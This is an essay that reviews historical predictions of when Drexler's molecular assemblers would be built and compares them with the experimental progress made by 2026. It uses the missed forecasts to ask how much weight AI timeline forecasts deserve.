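# Missed predictions of molecular manufacturing and what they say about AI forecasts

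## What were molecular assemblers, and what does it mean to judge one forecast by another?

Molecular manufacturing is a proposed way of making products by mechanically guiding reactive molecules into place under programmed control. The American engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed it in a scientific paper in 1981. In 1986 he popularized it with a book about assemblers, which are programmable machines of molecular size that could build a wide range of structures, including the parts of more assemblers. Many of the people who took up the idea expected working assemblers between 2000 and 2025, but as of 2026 nobody has built one. Some of those people, and communities that grew out of theirs, later forecast the arrival of AI powerful enough to remake the economy. This raises the question of whether the earlier misses should count against the later forecasts.

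### What Drexler proposed

In *Molecular engineering* (1981), Drexler built his case on machines that cells already contain. The ribosome links amino acids into a protein in the order a strand of RNA specifies, and the finished chain folds into a working part. If engineers learned to design new proteins, bacteria could manufacture them, and the parts would bump together in solution and stick, much as the ribosome's fifty-odd proteins do. The resulting protein machines would hold reactive molecules in exact positions while bonds formed. Engineers would use them to build a second generation of machines from harder, more densely bonded material, and these machines could work at low pressure or extreme temperatures.

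Chemists in 1981 could not predict how natural proteins fold, but Drexler argued that a designer would only need to find some proteins that fold predictably. A chain of 1,000 amino acids has some 10¹³⁰⁰ possible sequences, so even if only a minute fraction folded predictably, there would be plenty to choose from. He argued throughout by analogy with biology and ordinary engineering. He offered no detailed design, which he thought unnecessary for showing that the plan was feasible, and he warned twice that it would be foolish to play down the time and effort involved.

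Drexler introduced the name "assemblers" in *Engines of Creation* (1986), a book for general readers. In its opening chapter, *Engines of Construction*, he gave the name to the second-generation machines and claimed that they would bond atoms together "in virtually any stable pattern". A ribosome can only add amino acids to the end of a chain, whereas an assembler could attach almost any reactive molecule that chemists use anywhere on the surface of the object under construction. Drexler said elsewhere in the book that some possible things would be beyond an assembler's reach, although his description is easy to read as a machine that makes anything. Freitas and Merkle (2004) point out this limit in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a survey of such designs, and add that the phrase "universal assembler" occurs in Drexler's book only in a section heading.

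Drexler pictured the machine as a box with a stubby arm about a hundred atoms long, a device that reads an instruction tape, and conveyors that bring in supplies. One step would go roughly like this. A conveyor delivers a small reactive group of atoms to the tool at the tip of the arm. The tape, a long molecule with a pattern of bumps on it, advances to the next instruction, and the reader converts the bumps into motions of the arm. The arm swings to the chosen spot on the workpiece and presses the group against it. A bond forms on contact, the tool lets go, and the workpiece is a few atoms larger. The arm changes its tool if the next bond requires a different one, and the cycle repeats.

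Mechanosynthesis means making or breaking chemical bonds by positioning molecules mechanically. In an ordinary flask, reagents move randomly until they collide at a suitable angle, so the chemist has little control over where on a large molecule the reaction happens. Drexler gives the example of a lumpy molecule with a hundred hydrogen atoms on its surface. Stirring in a reagent will seldom remove one particular hydrogen and leave the rest. A machine that held both the molecule and the reagent could select that atom by its location. It could also push them together, using force to supply some of the energy that a reaction in solution has to get from heat.

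Drexler assumed that an assembler would place about a million atoms a second. A gram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²² atoms, so a lone assembler would need around 1.6 billion years to build one gram. The argument therefore depends heavily on assemblers copying themselves. In a passage that Freitas and Merkle reproduce, Drexler supposed that an assembler and everything it needs to reproduce itself (tape, tape reader, extra arms, a simple computer) come to a billion atoms. At a million atoms a second, it copies itself in 1,000 seconds. Because every copy also makes copies, the number doubles each period and passes 68 billion after 36 periods, or ten hours, whereas the original machine alone would make only 36 copies in that time. In less than a day the machines would weigh a ton, given enough raw material.

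The first assembler might be very expensive, but later ones would cost little more than their ingredients. MIT Technology Review's *It's a Small, Small, Small, Small World* compares them to potatoes, which contain intricate molecular machinery but sell for less than a dollar a pound because a potato can make more potatoes. *Nanotechnology for the Technical Reader*, from the Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded in 1986, concedes that molecular manufacturing would be cheap only with self-replication or some other way to multiply production capacity. Drexler expected useful products before assemblers, but the abundance he described depended on getting a first general-purpose machine to work.

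Drexler made the technical case in *Nanosystems* (1992), six years after the popular one. He reworked his doctoral thesis for the book and calculated how far heat would shake a molecular part out of position, how often a bond would form in the wrong place, and how much energy the machinery would waste. One design is an arm 100 nanometres long (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre) with about four million atoms. Drexler estimated its error rate at perhaps one in 10¹⁵.

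Drexler had also changed his mind about the layout. In *Engines of Creation 2.0*, the anniversary edition of his popular book, Drexler (2006) called tiny self-replicating machines needlessly complex and inefficient. He preferred a desktop factory, in which small machines build blocks and larger machines join the blocks into products. According to the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, *Nanosystems* claims that a system of this sort could make a one-kilogram object in under 10,000 seconds (about 2.8 hours) and double its own production equipment in the same time. The factory would now copy itself, instead of each assembler doing so, but the expected economics were the same. These claims all rested on calculations about machines that nobody yet knew how to build, and scientists have never agreed on whether they could work.

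### Assemblers and nanoscale science

In 1986 Drexler used "nanotechnology" as another word for this molecular technology. By his account, researchers working on thin coatings, small particles and advanced transistors soon found that interest in their work multiplied when they called it nanotechnology. In 2001 the United States launched the National Nanotechnology Initiative, a multi-billion-dollar research programme, and Drexler complains that its organisers kept molecular manufacturing out of it entirely. He is an interested party and may be unfair about their motives, but the meaning of the word has clearly changed.

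Most of nanoscale science, the wider field of materials, chemistry and devices at 1 to 100 nanometres, has nothing to do with assemblers. Open Philanthropy counts only the programmable manufacture of large objects as molecular manufacturing. That excludes carbon nanotubes, scanning tunnelling microscopes (which can move single atoms on a surface) and DNA origami (in which strands of DNA fold into designed shapes). The 2015 US federal budget provided more than $1.5 billion for the National Nanotechnology Initiative, yet Open Philanthropy found no focused research effort on molecular manufacturing.

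Even "assembler" is sometimes used more loosely. *A molecular assembler that produces polymers*, a chemistry paper, credits Drexler with the concept of a device that guides reactions by positioning reactive molecules with atomic precision. This description omits the program and the ability to make more assemblers, the features that made the idea matter. Neither a molecule labeled an assembler nor the large research field that shares a name with Drexler's proposal is what he predicted, so neither vindicates the original forecasts.

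### How an old forecast can be evidence about a new one

A timeline forecast gives a date for a technology's arrival, or a probability that it will arrive by some date. This differs from claiming that the technology is possible. The Foresight Institute separates the two claims in its account of *Engines of Creation*, expressing confidence that important technologies will evolve to the limits set by physics, but no confidence about how, when or at what cost. Drexler still gave a range of ten to fifty years, and others were bolder. If the technology hasn't arrived by the forecast date, that is direct evidence against the timeline but only indirect evidence against the technology being possible.

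Suppose a builder promises a client a new kitchen in six weeks. She could go through his plan and find that the units have arrived, the plumber is booked and each task has a reasonable amount of time. This is the inside view, which means forecasting from the details of the case. Or she could take the outside view, which means forecasting from how similar cases turned out. If eight of the builder's last ten kitchens ran late, and the typical one took twice as long as he had promised, she might expect hers to take twelve weeks. Those ten kitchens are a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to the new one to inform a forecast about it. The share that ran late, 80%, is the base rate.

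The outside view is useful because it requires no knowledge of plumbing and allows for problems nobody thought to plan for. But someone has to choose the reference class, and this builder's kitchens, all his jobs and every builder's kitchens may well have different base rates.

A very short record can also shift a forecast, though by less. If half the builders in town finish late 80% of the time and the other half 20% of the time, a client who doesn't know which kind she has hired should put the chance of a late kitchen at 50%. Then she learns that one of her builder's earlier jobs ran late. Unreliable builders are four times as likely to finish late, so the probability that she has hired one rises from 50% to 80%, and the chance that her own kitchen runs late rises to 68% (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Her forecast shifts only because she assumes that builders differ in some lasting way. If a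 freak storm caused the earlier delay, she should stay at 50%.

The nanotechnology record is arguably closer to one missed forecast than to many independent ones. Many people gave dates, but all for the same machine, and when it failed to appear they were all wrong together.

Which later estimates the client should doubt depends on why the earlier job was late. If the builder is an optimist, or underestimates jobs to win work, she should be wary of his next estimate, even for a garden wall. If the job was late because old houses have hidden rotten joists that anyone opening up a wall will find, she should also be wary of a stranger's estimate for the kitchen next door, however good the stranger's reputation.

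### Two routes from nanotechnology to AI

The newer forecasts concern transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Holden Karnofsky set out a definition along these lines for Open Philanthropy in 2016. Muehlhauser reported in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”* that most people who came across the definition misunderstood it. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) notes that Karnofsky gave examples, such as AI that outperforms people in a wide array of jobs, but objects that it remains far from obvious what a change on that scale would amount to. An assembler would be easier to recognise, since one could watch whether it builds to a program, whereas transformative AI is defined by its effects, and people could argue for years about whether those had occurred.

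The nanotechnology record could bear on these AI forecasts because the two fields shared some people. *Engines of Creation* has a chapter on thinking machines, and the Foresight Institute names artificial general intelligence and advanced nanotechnology as the two central technologies in its picture of the future. When the institute started a blog in May 2000, the first post announced a paper on how to build a general intelligence. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, wrote the foreword to *Engines of Creation* and supervised Drexler's 1991 thesis, *Molecular machinery and manufacturing with applications to computation*. If people in these circles tended to mistake the possible for the imminent, they may have kept the habit when they turned to AI, but that gives no reason to doubt a forecaster who never had anything to do with nanotechnology.

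The missed predictions could also bear on AI forecasts that make the same kind of claim, whoever makes them. Drexler started from a working example in nature, the ribosome, and argued that a machine would surpass it. The machine would help to build its own successors, so change would be slow up to a threshold and very fast after it. He expected the result to match the industrial revolution, antibiotics and nuclear weapons combined. Some forecasts of transformative AI make much the same argument, with the human brain in place of the ribosome, and AI that does AI research in place of the assembler that builds assemblers. If such claims usually come true late or not at all, they deserve less trust even from people with spotless records. The weak point in this reasoning is the resemblance, because two arguments can look alike even when one of them describes systems that already exist and that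 people can measure.

The question is whether the failure of assemblers to arrive on time should lower the probability a reader gives to AI timeline forecasts, by either route, and if so by how much. The progress of deep learning, the method behind current AI systems, may instead make molecular manufacturing the wrong comparison.

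## When did their proponents expect assemblers to work?

In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler gave a range of ten to fifty years, or 1996 to 2036. That range has ten years left in 2026, so strictly speaking the founding forecast hasn't failed. The forecasts that failed came later, when Drexler and others gave single years or much narrower ranges.

Drexler argued in the book's third chapter that it is safer to predict what is possible than when it will arrive. An engineer can check a proposed machine against known physics long before anyone has the tools to build it, but can't check a date this way, because the date depends on what thousands of people decide to work on, who pays them and what goes wrong. Drexler made the same argument six years later, when Eisenhart (1992) interviewed him in *Nanotechnology Separating Myth From Reality* and asked for a time frame. He replied that approximating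 a molecule's behaviour was much easier than estimating, even roughly, what a world full of researchers would do over a span of years.

Early reviewers disagreed about how long assemblers would take to develop. Hans Moravec, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, understood Drexler's estimate to be under fifty years and agreed with it. The New York Times's reviewer expected it to take a long time, because evolution had needed about two billion years to get from the first proteins to a nerve cell. The reviewer's conclusion has held up better than most of the dates predicted later, although evolution is a poor guide to the pace of engineering because it involves no deliberate design.

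### Fifteen years

On 26 June 1992 Drexler testified before a US Senate subcommittee chaired by Al Gore. Gore asked how far off molecular manufacturing was, and what Drexler would expect by 2010 if it got the kind of public and private support that biotechnology had enjoyed over the previous decade. Drexler said this was one of the hardest questions to answer, because he could calculate how molecular machinery would behave but not how fast a research programme would move. *It's a Small, Small World*, Reason magazine's account of the hearing, quotes the estimate he usually gave: "15 years would not be surprising for major, large-scale applications."

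Fifteen years from the hearing is the middle of 2007. Drexler committed himself to less than it seems, because an outcome that "would not be surprising" might have a probability of 20% or of 60%. He was also answering a question about generous funding, which molecular manufacturing never got. But he introduced the figure as his common answer, which suggests that he also gave it to people who hadn't mentioned such funding. Since large-scale applications would come after the first working assembler, his answer implies an assembler before 2007.

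The Reason article drops the hedge within a few lines. It describes, with some irony, disease, aging, poverty and hunger all disappearing on the same schedule: "And all of it would happen in 15 years!"

Drexler explained to Eisenhart how he had reached his estimate. He started with an atomic force microscope, which feels a surface with a very fine tip, and proposed attaching a protein to the tip to grip molecules. Several laboratory researchers had told him that a crude prototype looked like a few months' work. Developing it into a capable system and learning to build with it might take five years, and by then machines with a hundred moving parts would be plausible. Such a machine could itself build molecular structures, including more machines of the same sort. Making products in quantities large enough to see would then take several years. Perhaps another five years, with large sums of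 money coming in towards the end, would lead to advanced molecular manufacturing. Drexler said that the steps added up to fifteen years, but that he "wouldn't place any great confidence on that number".

He was right to be wary of adding up a plausible time for each step. The resulting date tends to be too early, because steps overrun by more than they finish ahead. Suppose a project has three stages, each with an even chance of taking five years or ten. Five years is a plausible time for each stage, but the whole project has only a one in eight chance of finishing in fifteen years, and on average it takes twenty-two and a half. These figures also assume that every stage eventually succeeds.

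Drexler had become more optimistic shortly before he gave these answers. Eisenhart reminded him that he had once considered the technology very long-term but now thought some of it was fairly near. Drexler attributed the change partly to better laboratory tools and partly to his own work, which had shifted from the distant end products to the first steps. He now believed that a handful of people with fairly cheap equipment could make impressive advances in about a year. Working out how to start a project may well make someone feel closer to finishing it, even if the later stages are no easier.

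Other people were getting impatient. In 1993 *Nanotech Engines of Hyperbole*, an article in Wired, described Drexler and a colleague designing a molecular robot arm on a computer. Sceptical chemists admitted that the simulated bearings and gears would work if someone could push the particles into place. The writer pointed out that seven years had passed since *Engines of Creation* and asked how long it would be before anyone could do this.

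### The 1995 dates

In August 1995 Wired published the years in which five researchers expected a molecular assembler. The chemist Richard Smalley gave 2000, the chemist Robert Birge 2005, the computer scientist J. Storrs Hall 2010, Drexler 2015 and the materials scientist Donald Brenner 2025. The average is 2011, but the predictions ranged from five years away to thirty. None came with a probability, so a reader can't tell whether Drexler was nearly sure of an assembler by 2015 or thought it as likely to come after that year as before.

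In 1992 Drexler thought large-scale applications by 2007 would not be surprising, but by 1995 he did not expect even the assembler until 2015. He had already used that date in a 1993 statement in Wired, which is in Elon University's database of old predictions. He wrote that trends in miniaturization pointed to "remarkable results around 2015", when devices would shrink to molecular size and a million 1993 supercomputers would fit in a pocket. He mentioned building them from molecules, but he based the date on the trend in shrinking electronics, so the statement is not an assembler forecast.

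Smalley's is the strangest of the five dates, because he later became Drexler's chief scientific critic. He had helped to discover buckminsterfullerene, a molecule of sixty carbon atoms, and would share a Nobel Prize for it in 1996. Reason reports that around 1993 he was calling himself a fan of Drexler and giving Drexler's books to the governors of his university. His hopes at the time were fairly modest. Researchers could already push atoms around a surface with the tip of a scanning tunnelling microscope, but they couldn't hold an atom between two tips and lift it. Smalley wanted to use a pair of carbon nanotubes as fingers and said that picking something up with them would be "a great milestone". If he would have called such a device an assembler, 2000 was ambitious but not absurd. This is a guess about what he meant, but his later remarks make it a reasonable one.

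Two years after the Wired dates, Pescovitz asked Smalley when the technology would take off. "There's no sensible way of telling right now," Smalley replied in *Scientists Pursue an Atomic Bricklayer*, published in November 1997. He was already raising the two objections he would become known for, that fingers made of atoms are too fat to fit among the atoms they are arranging and too sticky to let go of what they are holding. But he did not yet think they were fatal. If the finger had a catalyst or an enzyme at its end to manage the chemistry, he told Pescovitz, "then I think you can do it".

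Smalley had more doubts about the size of the machine. Drexler's abundance requires assemblers about a micrometre across, so that billions fit in a coffee cup. Smalley said that if each one took up a cubic centimetre, it would be years before they made anything. A quarter-litre cup would hold only 250 of them, and if each placed a million atoms a second, as Drexler proposed, they would need more than six million years to make a gram of carbon. So the assembler that Smalley thought possible in 1997 was a programmable tool with an enzyme at its tip, perhaps far too large to make products cheaply by copying itself.

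Six years after expecting an assembler in five years, Smalley had rejected Drexler's version. *Drexler Smalley Debate* recounts that he set out his "fat fingers" and "sticky fingers" objections in Scientific American in September 2001, and that he did not think such assemblers were physically possible.

Also in 1995, seven members of the Extropians, an online circle of libertarian technology enthusiasts, gave dates for a range of future developments, including indefinite human lifespans and machines that reproduce by consuming asteroids. The seven included Drexler and the computer scientist Nick Szabo. Assemblers would make both developments much easier, but ordinary medicine might extend lives without them, and a self-reproducing mining machine could be the size of a town. The dates are therefore at best a loose guide to when the group expected assemblers.

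### Yudkowsky's 2010

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became one of the best-known writers on the dangers of AI, gave the most detailed forecast in 1999, when he was about twenty. Ben Garfinkel's essay *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* quotes a passage from that year in which Yudkowsky guessed that nanotechnology would arrive "no later than 2010" and said he believed Drexler's ballpark figure was then 2013. The Drexler figure is second-hand, but it fits with the forecast of 2015 that Drexler gave in Wired.

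Yudkowsky thought that what nanotechnology still lacked was mostly information. Machines could already produce any sequence of DNA, cells could turn that DNA into protein, and microscope probes could place single atoms and had recently formed chemical bonds. He thought that about a hundred kilobytes of data from the future, describing the right protein, would produce nanotechnology overnight. He also recalled a graph of the smallest size at which people could manipulate materials, which reached the scale of atoms in about 2035, but he set it aside because it predated the microscopes that could move atoms.

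Yudkowsky also relied on the "artificial atom", which he thought had in a sense already made molecular nanotechnology obsolete. Raymond Ashoori, a physicist at Bell Labs, had made one in a gallium arsenide crystal. As Reason explains, it was an empty space into which he could move electrons one at a time. Physicists could choose how many electrons it held, so it behaved in some ways like an atom of their own design. It could not pick up a molecule or attach one to another, and it brought nobody closer to building an assembler. Exciting news had led Yudkowsky to discard a slow trend that pointed to 2035, and some of that news was irrelevant.

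In *The Plan to Singularity*, which he kept revising into 2000 and beyond, Yudkowsky (1999) estimated when each of several technologies would arrive if progress continued at its current pace and none of the others came first. He gave nanotechnology a 95% chance of arriving between 2002 and 2020, a 65% chance of arriving between 2007 and 2015, and a 50% chance of arriving by 2012. Recent breakthroughs and large announced investments had since persuaded him that the 50% date might be 2010 or earlier. If those investments included the planned National Nanotechnology Initiative, he was counting money that went almost entirely to other kinds of research.

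Yudkowsky explained that he had interpolated between expert guesses and adjusted for developments since 1995. The guess he cited was Drexler's estimate of 2015, published in Wired. His own date was therefore partly based on Drexler's, so the two should not count as independent estimates that agree.

*The Plan to Singularity* also contains dates that Yudkowsky called targets. He wanted a self-improving AI finished by 2010, and preferably by 2005, because he feared that nanotechnology would otherwise arrive first and destroy humanity. Drexler had drawn a similar distinction between targets and forecasts when he discussed Japanese research with Eisenhart. A five-year project there had aimed at self-organizing, self-repairing molecular systems and fallen far short. Drexler thought it fairer to ask whether having that goal had led the researchers to spend their money better. That is a sensible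 way to judge a target but not a forecast, and Yudkowsky's target for AI rested on a forecast, his date of 2010 for nanotechnology.

Boys Who Cried AI, an archive of failed predictions, gives a more alarming version of Yudkowsky's forecast, in which he wrote in 1999 that molecular nanotechnology had a "greater than 70% chance" of arriving between 2003 and 2015. It cites Garfinkel's essay, but the essay's section on nanotechnology quotes a different passage, so the wording is best treated as unverified and Yudkowsky's documented figures are better to use. The claim is still plausible, because the documented figures imply a chance of somewhere between 65% and 95% for those years, depending on how he would have spread the probability outside 2007 to 2015.

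Yudkowsky didn't soon become more cautious. Early in 2001, in a mailing-list thread about what 2008 would bring, he wrote that nanotechnology had advanced much faster than he had expected.

As late as 2005, Mike Treder, a co-founder of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, was at least as confident. In a column on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, he declined to predict when human-level AI would arrive, saying that he and his colleagues were not experts in it. But he said they were experts on advanced nanotechnology, and did "feel safe in stating" that general-purpose molecular manufacturing was likely within ten years.

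In his best-known statement to Congress, *Testimony of Ray Kurzweil on the Societal Implications of Nanotechnology*, the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil (2003) told a House committee that most technology would be "nanotechnology" by the 2020s. He had calculated that devices shrink by a factor of 5.6 in each dimension every decade. At that rate, a part three micrometres wide would shrink to about a hundred nanometres in twenty years. Ordinary computer chips can satisfy that prediction without assemblers, so the testimony isn't an assembler forecast, although Kurzweil sometimes appears in lists of them.

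### How late the forecasts are

A lateness ratio is the time elapsed since a forecast divided by the time its author allowed. In 1995, Drexler allowed twenty years. Thirty-one have passed, so his ratio is 31 ÷ 20, or about 1.6. The ratios below are calculated in calendar years, with elapsed time measured to December 2026.

| Forecaster | Made in | Wording | Date given | Stated confidence | Lateness ratio | Source |
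|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drexler | 1986 | Ten to fifty years | 1996–2036 | A range, no probability | 0.8 to 4.0 | *Engines of Creation* |
| Drexler | 1992 | "15 years would not be surprising" | 2007 | Hedged; for large-scale applications | 2.3 | Reason |
| Drexler | 1992 | "it adds up to fifteen years" | 2007 | No "great confidence" | 2.3 | Eisenhart |
| Smalley | 1995 | Year only | 2000 | None | 6.2 | Wired, August 1995 |
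| Birge | 1995 | Year only | 2005 | None | 3.1 | Wired, August 1995 |
| Hall | 1995 | Year only | 2010 | None | 2.1 | Wired, August 1995 |
| Drexler | 1995 | Year only | 2015 | None | 1.6 | Wired, August 1995 |
| Brenner | 1995 | Year only | 2025 | None | 1.0 | Wired, August 1995 |
| Drexler, according to Yudkowsky | 1999 | "the ballpark figure of 2013" | 2013 | Second-hand | 1.9 | *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* |
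| Yudkowsky | 1999 | "no later than 2010" | 2010 | "My own guess" | 2.5 | *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* |
| Yudkowsky | 1999 | "the 50% point being 2012" | 2012, later 2010 or earlier | 65% for 2007–2015; 95% for 2002–2020 | 2.1, or 2.5 for 2010 | Yudkowsky |
| Treder | 2005 | "within the next ten years" | 2015 | "feel safe in stating" | 2.1 | IEET |

These ratios are lower bounds, because nobody has built an assembler yet. If someone builds one in 2045, the ratio will be 2.5 for Drexler's 1995 forecast and 10 for Smalley's. If nobody ever does, the ratios will grow without limit. A ratio below 1 means that the predicted date hasn't passed, which is true only of the latest date in the range in *Engines of Creation*.

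The ratio makes short forecasts look much worse than long ones. Smalley's is six times Brenner's, although both men answered the same question in the same month and neither prediction has come true. Brenner's date passed only last year, so his ratio will stay close to 1 for some time. Averaging the column would therefore give a misleading figure for the typical delay.

Hall in 1995, Drexler in 1995 and 1999, Yudkowsky in 1999 and Treder in 2005 all gave years from 2010 to 2015. The predicted date stayed roughly the same over that decade, so the expected wait shrank from as much as twenty years to ten, as it should if the work is on schedule. An outsider in 2005 might have found this consistency reassuring, but much of it may have come from the forecasters listening to one another. Yudkowsky had borrowed from Drexler, and Treder was promoting Drexler's proposal.

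### How confident were they?

Drexler hedged his dates. He gave a forty-year range in 1986, and in 1992 he qualified his estimate of fifteen years both times he gave it. He was confident, however, that molecular manufacturing would be a dominant manufacturing technology of the twenty-first century, which could still come true by 2100. He told Eisenhart that he knew of nobody who had looked closely at the technology, understood the analysis, and still doubted this.

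His caution also made him hard to prove wrong. If assemblers had arrived in 2007, his answer to Gore would have looked prophetic, and since they didn't, he can fairly reply that he only said it wouldn't be surprising. He regularly gave the fifteen-year figure, including to people who might fund the work, without attaching a probability that anyone could check later, and listeners remembered the figure rather than his caution.

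In *Nanotechnology 1996*, the science columnist Edward Willett (1996) wrote that predictions ranged from 15 to 50 years, "which is another way of saying nobody knows when". He added that it might never happen.

Wired gave only a year for each prediction, so it is unclear what the five researchers meant. If they meant the year by which an assembler was as likely as not to exist, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would miss half the time. A single piece of bad luck could also have made all five miss. But bad luck is a better explanation for a researcher whose date passed a few years ago than for Smalley, whose date passed twenty-six years ago.

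Yudkowsky and Treder were both confident. Yudkowsky gave a 95% chance that assemblers would arrive between 2002 and 2020, which left at most a 5% chance that 2020 would pass without one, as it did. If he split the remaining 5% evenly between too early and too late, he gave that outcome about one chance in forty. He called his numbers guesses, but someone who is only guessing should give a wider range. Treder said only "likely", which leaves more room for error, but he had separated what he was expert in from what he wasn't, and the forecast he felt safe making was within his expertise.

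The surviving dates are also a skewed sample, because people who name a year get quoted, while people who say they can't tell leave no date to check. Smalley's 1995 answer has a ratio of 6.2, but his better answer in 1997 has none. The believers did think about tracking their accuracy. In March 2001 a member of the Extropians' mailing list asked for someone to collect the list's failed predictions. He had tried searching the archive himself but gave up because it took too long. GBurch1 (2001) replied that he had written down some of his own predictions three years earlier.

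In 1992, John Walker, a founder of the software company Autodesk, expected that a desktop appliance would one day make anything from a digital model. He correctly predicted that this would not happen "within the lifetime of AutoCAD Release 13 or 14", as Eisenhart quotes him.

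## What has been built by 2026?

An assembler, as Drexler described it, must meet four conditions. It must be programmable, so that making a new product takes new instructions rather than a new machine. It must form chemical bonds by positioning molecules instead of leaving them to collide. It must make a wide range of products, and it must be able to make its own parts. At least some of the predictions came true if a machine built by 2026 meets all four conditions; otherwise, every prediction whose date has passed was wrong.

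Speed is not one of the conditions, so a slow assembler could still qualify. Only the system as a whole has to make its own parts, not each arm inside it, so Drexler's later desktop factory could meet that condition. "A wide range" is the vaguest condition. It should mean more than one family of molecules, but it can't mean everything, which Drexler never claimed.

### Moving atoms with a tip

At IBM in 1989, Don Eigler and Erhard Schweizer spelled the company's name with 35 xenon atoms on a nickel surface. They lowered the tip of a scanning tunnelling microscope until an atom clung to it weakly, dragged the atom across the surface, and raised the tip to leave it behind. The job took 22 hours at 4 kelvin (−269 °C), according to the essay *Nanotechnology was the AI of the 2000s. What can we learn?* They averaged about 38 minutes per atom. Drexler expected an assembler to place a million atoms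 a second, roughly two billion times faster.

Eigler and Schweizer could have written any short word, so their method was programmable in a modest sense. But they made no chemical bonds, since xenon hardly reacts with anything, and only the cold kept its atoms in place.

Two Japanese experiments achieved mechanosynthesis, the use of mechanical force to break and form chemical bonds. In 2003 Noriaki Oyabu and colleagues gently pressed the tip of an atomic force microscope against a silicon surface and pulled out one chosen atom. They also put an atom back into a hole, using only force and no electric current. In 2008 Yoshiaki Sugimoto and colleagues swapped single atoms between tip and surface at room temperature, and wrote "Si" in silicon atoms in a layer of tin. An atom in a silicon surface shares electrons with its neighbours, so moving it means breaking strong bonds and forming new ones.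 The method could produce only a flat pattern in two elements.

The tip was a weak point. Researchers often prepare a tip by touching it to the surface, which leaves a partly random arrangement of atoms at its end (Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues, 2025, *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*). Because the tip is one of the two reagents, a chemist who doesn't know how its atoms are arranged can't expect the same reaction twice.

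Other researchers use the microscope's current to knock selected hydrogen atoms off a hydrogen-coated silicon surface, then let in a gas that reacts only at the bare spots. This method has produced transistors built around a single atom. Zyvex, a Texas company that James Von Ehr founded in 1997 to develop assemblers, went on to sell equipment for it. But the gas molecules still arrive by diffusion and land in random orientations. Barrera and colleagues note that the method can so far place only a few elements with atomic precision, including phosphorus and arsenic.

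Software has begun to take over from the operators. Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States has developed an AI system that arranges single molecules, as AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026) reports. Techno-Science's *Cette IA construit un matériau, molécule par molécule* describes a test in which the system arranged 37 carbon monoxide molecules in a honeycomb on copper, using about 900 operations over more than 25 hours. It adjusted the speed and electrical settings of each push based on the results of earlier ones. As intended, electrons in the honeycomb behaved much as they do in graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick.

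An operator still had to repair the tip at times. The pattern took about 40 minutes per molecule, about the same pace as IBM's letters 37 years earlier, although a structure with working electronic properties presumably has to be more exact than a legible word. The Oak Ridge system is a great improvement in programming but not in chemistry, because the molecules formed no bonds with one another.

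### Building with carbon

The strongest candidate comes from CBN Nano Technologies, an Ottawa company funded by the Canadian government and the Canadian Bank Note Company. Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, who wrote the survey of self-replicating machines that reproduces Drexler's early calculations, have co-written papers from the company.

CBN's researchers dealt with the tip's unknown structure by swapping the roles of tip and surface. Their probe ends in the workpiece, a flat, clean silicon crystal, and they scatter tall, upright molecules of known structure on the surface below it. Each molecule acts as a tip and produces an image of the crystal above it. An operator changes tools by moving the probe sideways to another molecule.

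In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) used this arrangement to build with pairs of carbon atoms. They began with a workpiece covered in hydrogen and removed two hydrogen atoms with pulses of voltage, leaving two silicon atoms ready to bond. The tool was a small cage of mostly carbon atoms, with a germanium atom at the top holding a carbon pair capped with iodine. They applied another voltage to remove the iodine well away from the building site, then lined up the exposed carbon with the two bare silicon atoms.

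After using electricity to prepare the reagents, they switched the voltage off and made the bond by movement alone. They brought the workpiece towards the tool, withdrew it, took an image, and tried again 50 picometres closer, which is less than half the length of the carbon pair. Eventually the carbon bonded to the silicon. When they pulled back, the bond between carbon and germanium broke, and the carbon pair settled across the gap between the two silicon atoms.

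The researchers placed nine pairs in the shape of an X, 18 carbon atoms in all. They also added carbon to carbon by pressing a second pair onto one already in place, making a chain of four atoms. In their longest tested sequence, they placed one pair (successful in 184 of 197 attempts), placed another beside it (71 of 73), extended one of them into a chain (45 of 49) and then extended the other (27 of 32). Multiplying these rates gives about a 70% chance of completing all four steps, which produce a pattern of eight carbon atoms. At the average success rate of 93%, a hundred-step sequence would finish without a mistake less than once in a thousand tries. Drexler assumed roughly one error in 10¹⁵ for his calculations in *Nanosystems*.

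These results bear on an objection Smalley raised in 1997. He told Pescovitz that 10 or 20 atoms take part in a typical reaction and that each can move in three directions, so a builder has to control as many as 60 motions at once. CBN's researchers control only three, which set the position of the workpiece relative to the tool. The rest depends on the design of the tool and the preparation of the site.

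The companion experiments in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026) show this. On bare silicon, without the hydrogen coating and the two prepared atoms, the same tool left its carbon behind in only 107 of 197 attempts, and often pulled out a silicon atom instead. The researchers then made a tool with shorter legs, replacing the germanium with carbon, which holds the carbon pair more tightly. It removed a silicon atom in all 163 attempts and never left carbon behind. They used it to cut an L-shaped pit about ten atoms in size, and in another test picked up a stray atom that an earlier step had left on the surface. Smalley was right that pushing atoms at each other isn't enough. He also thought suitable chemistry at the fingertip could solve the problem, and for these few reactions it has.

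One reason for caution is that both 2026 papers are preprints from a company that wants to sell atomically precise manufacturing. Blue and colleagues state that they have filed patents and keep the underlying data private. Another reason is that the researchers identify what they have built mainly by comparing microscope images with simulated ones, and such images can mislead. In *From London to Morse via Binnig, Quate, and Gerber* (Alonso Perez, Blunt and colleagues, 2026), physicists from Nottingham recall how they and others saw bright lines between molecules exactly where hydrogen bonds should be. Two Czech physicists then showed that movement of the probe tip could account for almost all of the effect.

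The Nottingham images came from a different kind of microscope. CBN has more evidence than a single image, because Cowie and colleagues checked each product with a fresh tool molecule and ruled out known defects. Their evidence is good for single carbon pairs but a little weaker for the four-atom chain, because the simulated image contains a feature that the real one lacks. They attribute this difference to limited resolution.

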